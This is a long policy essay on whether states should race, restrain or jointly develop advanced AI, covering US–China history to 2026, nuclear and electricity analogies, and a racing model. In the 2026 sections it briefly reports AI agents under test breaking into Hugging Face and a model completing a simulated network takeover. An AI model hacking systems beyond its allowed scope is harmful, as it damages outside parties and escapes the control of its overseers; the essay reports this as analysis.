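# Cooperation versus dominance as national strategy for advanced AI

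## The three strategies and how the debate over them developed, 2014 to 2026

The debate over cooperation and dominance in artificial intelligence is about what a state should do if it expects AI to become decisive for national power. It started among philosophers and computer scientists in the mid-2010s, entered US policy around 2021 and had reached presidential summits by 2026. Most of it focuses on the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest systems, though the arguments would apply to any pair of rivals.

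Two thresholds recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier AI means the most capable models in existence at a given time. In September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In US government texts after that date, "SI" usually means AI of any kind rather than superintelligence as defined here.

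### Dominance, mutual restraint and joint development

A government that follows a dominance strategy seeks a large and lasting lead in advanced AI, alone or with allies. It builds faster than its rival by spending on data centres, energy and research, and slows the rival down by withholding chips and guarding secrets. It then turns its technical lead into military and economic strength, which it uses to set the terms on which everyone else gets the technology. In the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies races ahead and then offers terms to the rest. Some advocates want a lead big enough to bargain from strength, while others want a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on every rival. The strategy fails if the rival steals the models, catches up before the leader can use its advantage, or attacks because it fears the power the leader will gain,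 and it fails for everyone if the leader cannot control the AI it has built.

Mutual restraint means that rivals limit their own AI development on condition that the others do the same. The limit might be a ban on superintelligence, a cap on the size of training runs, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Each party needs verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement, and it must detect violations early enough to react. How early depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that secretly breaks the agreement needs to gain a decisive lead. If breakout took six months and inspectors needed a year to notice the violation, the agreement would not protect the other parties.

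Under joint development, several states build the most advanced AI in one project. Rivals then have less reason to race each other, and each can monitor the work from inside. But they have to agree on who directs the project, who receives its results, what happens to AI work outside it, and how governments that spy on one another can pool their best engineers. Rival states have never tried this with frontier AI.

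In practice, governments mix these strategies. A state can race and still agree to a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline that reduces the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. It can also seek a lead so that it can make others accept restraint later.

### What divides the advocates

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions, of which the risk of losing control matters most. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Someone who thinks this is likely will see the race as one that nobody can win, so even a selfish state has reason to hold back. Someone who thinks it is unlikely will see coming second as the main danger.

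Game theorists describe the problem of trust between rival states with two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to race while its rival holds back, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and least of all to hold back alone. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, though both would have preferred mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, so it wants to hold back if it expects its rival to do so and to race otherwise. People argue confidently about which game the United States and China are playing, but they have little evidence.

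A state that can reliably check whether its rival is keeping its promises has less need to trust the rival. Advocates of restraint therefore put much of their effort into technical means of verification, while sceptics object that software is easier to hide than missiles.

The remaining question is the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, would make takeoff faster. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and diplomats would have little time to negotiate once it began. A slow takeoff would give those behind more time to catch up and diplomats more time to negotiate.

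The practical contest has mostly been over compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Researchers publish their ideas and engineers change employers, but only a handful of firms can design and manufacture the most advanced chips, and a government can count those chips, license them or block their sale. Compute is therefore the obvious thing for a state to restrict if it wants to hold a rival back, and for inspectors to count. It is also the clearest example of a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. American officials present their chip controls as protection, but to Chinese officials the controls can look like a plan to keep China down and a reason to move faster.

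### 2014 to 2018: a principle, and the first talk of a race

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out much of the framework in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that competing projects would be tempted to skimp on safety for fear of losing. In response, he proposed the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He saw a case for committing early, while nobody could tell who would win. For instance, a firm might promise to share with everyone any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, which would cost it almost nothing when it made the promise. The book pushed the debate towards cooperation,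 but it was also the source of the idea of a winning lead, which officials in Washington later took up.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 nonbinding principles. One follows Bostrom's wording closely and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Another is that development teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory DeepMind, endorsed the principles.

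Governments moved the other way in the same year. In July, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to China to that document. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its know-how, but few people remember this. Musk replied within days that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

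In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its Charter, which took Asilomar's race avoidance further than anyone else had. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. This was a small private version of joint development. The clause does not address a leading project that is Chinese and state-backed, and OpenAI had already lobbied in a different direction. According to Transformer, citing reporting in the *New Yorker*, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and argued that his laboratory needed billions of dollars of public money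 to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Mark Zuckerberg also used the argument in 2018, when he warned senators questioning him about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The publication Transformer interprets the whole history of the race as largely a story that companies told to win contracts and avoid regulation. It has strong evidence that companies used the story, but that evidence doesn't settle whether the officials who acted on the story were wrong. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the policy.

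### 2021 to 2022: Washington makes the lead its goal

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners said the country was not ready to compete and that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Their report brought the idea of a race, which had been a company talking point, into official recommendations.

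Eighteen months later, the White House wanted a larger lead. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. A state can stay a couple of generations ahead by advancing its own technology faster, but trying to make the gap as large as possible also gives it a reason to slow its rival.

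Three weeks afterwards, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and barred Americans from helping Chinese firms produce such chips. The policy preceded the public excitement about AI that followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Transformer, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, traces the policy to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on the 2021 commission and, before that, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Some of the people most worried about the danger of AI therefore helped design the containment policy, so the debate does not divide neatly between people who worry about AI and people who don't.

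### 2023 to 2024: a call to stop and a call for a Manhattan Project

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. No major laboratory announced a pause, but the letter changed the range of demands that a politician could discuss by attaching a threshold and a number of months to restraint, which until then had been a matter of principles.

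In 2023 governments acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI but did not agree to limit its development. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September, and in November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. There 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to keep meeting and to study the risks together. A few weeks before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip export controls.

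Meanwhile, the arrival of ChatGPT had senior administration officials discussing AGI. According to Transformer, the idea spread through Washington that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got there first a decisive strategic advantage. Two widely read essays brought this idea to a larger audience in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a vast build-out of compute to beat China, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the entente.

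Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, combined the pursuit of dominance with safety conditions at home and some diplomacy abroad. Its main aim was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It told agencies to use AI for national security, protect American AI firms from foreign spies and attract foreign talent. It also gave the government's AI Safety Institute the task of testing frontier models and listed international governance among its aims. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024.

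Four weeks later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, dropped the conditions. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners suggested multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest military priority for the supplies they needed. Congress did not set up the programme, but a national race to AGI, which would have sounded eccentric two years earlier, was now an official proposal. By January 2025, when Axios reporters interviewed Biden's departing senior staff, every conversation came back to keeping China from winning.

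### 2025: dominance as the declared aim, prohibition as the demand

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." David Sacks, the new White House adviser on AI, argued that R1 showed that the AI race was very competitive and that Trump was right to revoke the order.

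In July the administration published *Winning the Race America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The language was stronger than Biden's, but in one respect the plan was less of a race to AGI, because several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the idea that it was imminent a distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology rather than Chinese. On that view the United States should sell its chips and models widely. Nvidia, the company that designs most of the advanced chips, said that export controls were misguided. "Dominance" had therefore come to cover two conflicting policies. A government trying to reach AGI first keeps the best chips from its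 rival, while one competing for market share may prefer that its rival depend on American chips.

The plan's opening line, that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, also drew attention abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it illustrates the security dilemma.

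The advocates of restraint also asked for more than before. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Unlike the 2023 letter, which had asked for a six-month pause, the statement set no end date and put the burden of proof on developers.

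### 2026: pacing, and the American refusal

In 2026 the companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace. The immediate cause was a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) describes more than a thousand agents hacking outside companies.

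After this, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Townhall, they urged the industry to slow the growth of capabilities and warned in particular against recursive self-improvement with no human in the loop. In 2023, by contrast, most signatories came from outside the leading laboratories.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, summarises its three stages as independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between American and other democratic laboratories, then some degree of international coordination that would include China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The order matters to the argument between the camps because Amodei was asking for restraint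 among allies first and with China last. Alberto thinks the plan need not endanger the Western lead, because China is too far behind to benefit from it. Beijing read the plan in much the same way and dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

Trump refused the next day. On a weekend trip to Ireland, he told reporters that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. He said some guardrails were possible but did not name any. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", which is close to what Putin said in 2017. The public seemed to disagree with him. Townhall, which supports the president's course, cites a September poll in which a majority, Trump voters included, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence,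 though it does not name the pollster.

What the companies got was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
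- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. On legislation, they said only that it "may make sense" to write the four steps into law later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

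At most the first stage of Amodei's pacing proposal survived in the accord. Townhall says that the developers agreed to embed third-party evaluators in their laboratories, which would be that stage, but a company can satisfy the text by working with an outside auditor who visits. None of the four layers addresses the speed of development, and his second stage, coordination on pace, has run into a legal problem in the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under antitrust law over their alleged coordination to "pace" development. A court could see rival firms that agree to slow down together as a cartel, so without an exemption or a statute, American companies may not be able to make such an agreement even when they want to.

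The accord was also a step back from an earlier position. In June, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. By the end of September he was describing his approach as corporate "self-policing". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence and three other officials, to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World". Its report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would put several of the accord's ideas into law. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, kept the 2025 sentence about a race for global dominance but changed the name of the technology.

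Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing resumed official talks on AI in May. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. When Trump met Xi in China in November, they also reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed this in an interview, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains it.

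In November the United States gave the plainest statement of its position so far. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains with nine partners, among them Japan, India and the United Kingdom, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed, which makes the group a coalition of suppliers and investors more than of democracies. Four days later Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", that its bad elements needed to be managed carefully, and that the United States would not allow anything to stifle it.

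Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) uses "globalist", as do VOA and Asianet Newsable. The Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust". Opposing globalist regulation rules out a treaty or an international regulator but leaves room for domestic law, whereas opposing robust regulation would rule out almost all regulation. "Globalist" is more likely, because three outlets reported it against one and Trump was speaking to foreign leaders.

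Policy on compute tightened in the same weeks. Business Standard reports that a new Commerce Department rule requires data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain a US licence before they pass advanced American chips to customers, because Chinese firms had been getting computing power offshore. The immediate push came from a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose affair with a woman under investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence strengthened advocates of stricter controls in Congress. Trump still allows licensed sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. IBTimes UK's *'We Want to Protect Our Geniuses'* reports that he repeated on 29 November that China should not have the more advanced Blackwell.

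Some of the most vocal advocates of the race had changed their emphasis by then. Wang, who bought the newspaper page in January 2025 and now heads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, reposted the essay and called for a pause and a ban.

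The administration responded by meeting the accord's signatories on 3 December and setting deadlines. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, these were 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls and each board committee's first meeting to review compliance. The next day Trump told reporters that the chip was the most powerful weapon in the world and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win, according to *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

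## Superweapon or general-purpose technology

Whether a government should race to build AGI depends on what it expects to gain by winning. People in this debate mostly compare AGI to one of two older technologies. If it is like the atomic bomb, the first state to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, so a lead of even a few months matters and coming second is dangerous. If it is like electricity, states gain power from it over decades as they learn to use it in their factories, offices and armies, and a short lead in models matters little.

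The disagreement comes down to whether the leader has time to turn its better system into power that the rival cannot resist before the rival builds an equally good one. If it does not, the lead cannot be decisive. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after its first atomic bomb test in July 1945, while the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. By contrast, American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, and no country could have kept the motor to itself for that long.

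### The superweapon picture

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay popularised the idea of AGI as a superweapon. He predicted that AGI will provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In the scenario "AI 2027", defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. Lindsay, who studies security at Georgia Tech, quotes both passages in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) in order to attack them. Military writers have also taken up the idea. Zweibelson, in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, one that goes beyond even nuclear precedents.

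Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, put the case more carefully to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Such a model might find and exploit enough flaws in an enemy's defences to allow a "splendid first cyber strike", a phrase adapted from a Cold War term for a nuclear attack so complete that the victim cannot strike back.

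That "wonder weapon" is only one of Mitre's five problems. The others are a systemic shift in the balance of power as armies adopt AGI, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently in world affairs, and instability caused by the race itself. On the systemic shift, he largely agrees with the comparison to electricity, granting that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. He does not estimate the probability of any of the five. In remarks accompanying the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon and to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead. The possibility of these outcomes is a good reason to prepare, but it is not enough to justify an all-out race.

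A government that sees advanced AI as a superweapon and thinks it can win the race to build it has reason to pursue dominance and to accept more risk in order to finish first. It also has to expect sabotage or preventive attack from a rival that reasons the same way. But a government that sees AI as a superweapon and doubts it will win has a strong reason to negotiate a ban. Fear of the bomb led to the Manhattan Project and later to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The case for racing therefore also depends on the premises that one's own side can get there first and can control what it builds.

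The belief that advanced AI gives a first-mover advantage can change policy whether or not it is true. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race driven by this belief as a serious danger to the United States in itself.

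Critics suspect that the belief comes in large part from people who profit from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies use AGI to end all other arguments without defining it. It cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, and missed its own goals. The example is a fair warning about forecasts, though today's systems already do much of what the initiative promised.

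### The electricity picture

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has given the most developed account of how general-purpose technologies change the balance of power. A general-purpose technology has so many uses that it transforms industries far from the one that invented it. Scholars had usually explained the rise of great powers by "leading sectors", in which a country invents a new industry, monopolises it for a while and grows rich on the profits. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that this focus on leading sectors is misplaced.

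He argues that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms have changed their machines, methods and staff to suit it, which takes decades. By then rival countries know about the invention too, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology fastest through the widest range of industries. A country's ability to do this depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers it trains and how well its universities and firms share what they know.

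The United States overtook Britain as the foremost economy in the late nineteenth century, though on the leading-sector account one might have expected Germany, with its superb chemists, to do so. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools that could cut identical, interchangeable parts. Mechanics who had learned the technique in gun factories carried it to sewing machines, then to bicycles and cars. The colleges that Congress had begun to fund in 1862 trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and professional societies standardised what they learned. American invention was much less impressive. In a *New Yorker* article that Ding's publisher quotes, Chang Che reports that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

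Ding's theory is based on only a few industrial revolutions, so it might not apply to the next one. It also explains which economy becomes the strongest over several decades, which leaves open whether a weapon could make one country dominant sooner.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar view from the technical side in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, adoption by people and firms, and the reorganisation of work needed to profit from those products. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A model that is right 95% of the time may do well on a test but be useless for setting drug doses until someone builds checks around it.

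The main example in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, left everything else in place and gained little. The gains came when a later generation of owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and retrained the workers. In slides presenting the argument, Narayanan writes that AI will transform society "over decades."

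If advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, a state competes by training people, removing obstacles to adoption and selling its technology abroad. White House advisers who defined winning by market share proposed much the same in 2025. On this view, a lead at the frontier matters little, so a rival's better model is not an emergency, and a state would neither lose nor gain much by pausing frontier development.

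*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a good objection, since a sufficiently capable AI system might do most of the work of redesigning a factory, which electricity could not help with.

### Four routes to military advantage

The superweapon view holds only if someone can explain how better software would defeat a nuclear-armed state. Advocates have proposed four ways this could happen.

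Cyberattacks need the least physical equipment. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, notes in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that physical war depends on logistics, whereas cyberwar takes place in the digital environment where AI operates and already moves at machine speed. A state with Mitre's million programmers could search its rival's military, power and telephone networks for flaws, prepare an attack on each, and launch the attacks simultaneously. But nearly all of them would have to work at the same moment, on systems the attacker cannot practice on, and the effects fade as engineers make repairs. Cutting off a rival's electricity achieves little if one of its submarine crews can still launch missiles, and it gives that crew a reason to launch them.

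A state might instead use AI against the nuclear forces themselves, by combining satellite images, undersea sensors and intercepted signals to find every mobile launcher and submarine. This would be very hard. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average five survive. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, it fails to destroy them all nearly two times in three. The rival can lower these odds further by building decoys and more launchers. This difficulty protects Russia and the United States better than it protects China, whose arsenal is much smaller, and Chinese planners could reasonably worry about an American breakthrough that Americans themselves thought unlikely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International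 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly spread destructive capability. If it mainly spreads capability, the great powers have more reason to cooperate to contain the spread.

Autonomous weapons offer a cruder advantage. Software that can fly and aim a drone without a pilot or a radio link would let an army use as many drones as it could buy. The difficulty is manufacturing, because a state with the best software but few drones would face one with adequate software and millions of drones. China dominates the world's production of small drones. Scharre describes the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition" and points out that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget.

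Lindsay has a more general objection to the idea of automated war. He argues that machines can gather data, make predictions and fire weapons, but that the judgement about goals and values that guides them remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age. He may be right, but this does not rule out a superweapon, since humans made every important judgement about Hiroshima and the bomb was still decisive. The rest of his scepticism depends on his belief that the chance of AGI by 2041 is approximately zero, which his opponents deny.

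The last route is economic growth. If AI systems could do research, design robots and run the factories that build more robots, the leading economy might grow at unprecedented rates. If two countries start equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the faster one is about three times as large after five years and about ten times as large after ten. It could then outbuild its rival in every weapon. If AI merely raises growth from 3 to 5 per cent, the gap after ten years is 21 per cent, which is useful but not decisive. Experiments, power stations and mines take time even when they are planned well, and the slowest step limits the pace of the whole process. Meanwhile, the rival can copy what works. This route therefore requires both very fast growth and a way to stop the technology from spreading for several years.

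### What happened in 2026

Evidence from cybersecurity shifted towards the superweapon view. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to firms that maintain critical software through Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, then tested it on a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model completed the takeover in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

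The July break-in at Hugging Face removes some of the doubt about artificial tests, since the target was a real company. A missile command network would be a much harder target.

The economy was slower to change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary controls but agrees with them about jobs. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that looked easy to automate. Narayanan's slides report that in 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since, so these figures are better evidence of how shallow early adoption can be than of current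 use.

Of the four routes, the slow adoption of AI across the economy counts mainly against growth, and somewhat against autonomous weapons, since armies also have to adopt the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker need not wait for an organisation to adopt anything. This is plainly true of criminals. But a state that wanted to disable another state's retaliation would still have to plan, prepare access and persuade its leaders that the attack would work, and no published test measures how long that takes.

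They respond to the cyber danger by pointing to the history of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems best. This history is reassuring if both sides have similar tools, but less so if a rival has a much better model and keeps it secret, which is the scenario that the superweapon view describes.

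### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI has no good equivalent of enriched uranium. A nonproliferation regime could focus on enriched uranium because a bomb-maker cannot easily do without it, whereas the core techniques of AI are public and, they say, a determined state can match the frontier within months. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but they have countless civilian uses. A model is also a file, so a spy who copies it has the finished product and does not still need a scarce material, as with a stolen bomb design.

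A bomb's success is also unmistakable, whereas AI improves unevenly across many skills and no single test shows everyone who has won. Leaders may therefore overestimate a rival's lead or their own. A misaligned AI system would also have aims, which a bomb does not.

The US nuclear monopoly also counts against the superweapon view. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, far longer than any lead Kapoor and Narayanan think plausible in AI. Yet even with about fifty bombs, it could not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. Its conversion time had been three weeks against Japan, which was already losing and could not retaliate in kind, but four years were not enough against a large, undefeated rival.

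The two pictures can both be right, because conversion time differs between fields and can change. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, made part of this argument in 2018. He wrote that military AI would spread quickly and leave first movers little advantage if it grew out of commercial products, but that existing powers might gain more from moving first if armies found commercial AI hard to adapt. In 2026 conversion looks fastest in cyberattack and much slower in anything that needs factories. If AI systems learn to do the work of adoption themselves, conversion will get faster in other fields too. The comparison with electricity, correct until then, would become a poor guide, because a lead of a few months that decides nothing now might decide a great deal.

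A state can also lengthen its rival's conversion time by hardening its own power grids, patching hospital networks and building command systems that still work when the network fails. These measures would make a first strike less decisive, and they are worth taking even if AGI never arrives. Researchers at RAND think that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition. Kapoor and Narayanan favour the same measures for their own reasons, but doubt that the US government is good at this sort of work, which would require it to legislate, find the money and coordinate many agencies.

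## How the danger of losing control changes the incentives to race

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh the gain from winning against the chance that a loss of control ruins both sides. Researchers have built several small mathematical models of this choice. Racing is rational in some of them and restraint in others, largely because the researchers assume different levels of danger.

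### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

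A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also adds that amount of risk to the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that figure is more than 1.

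The authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few sample values:

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
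| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than haste. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

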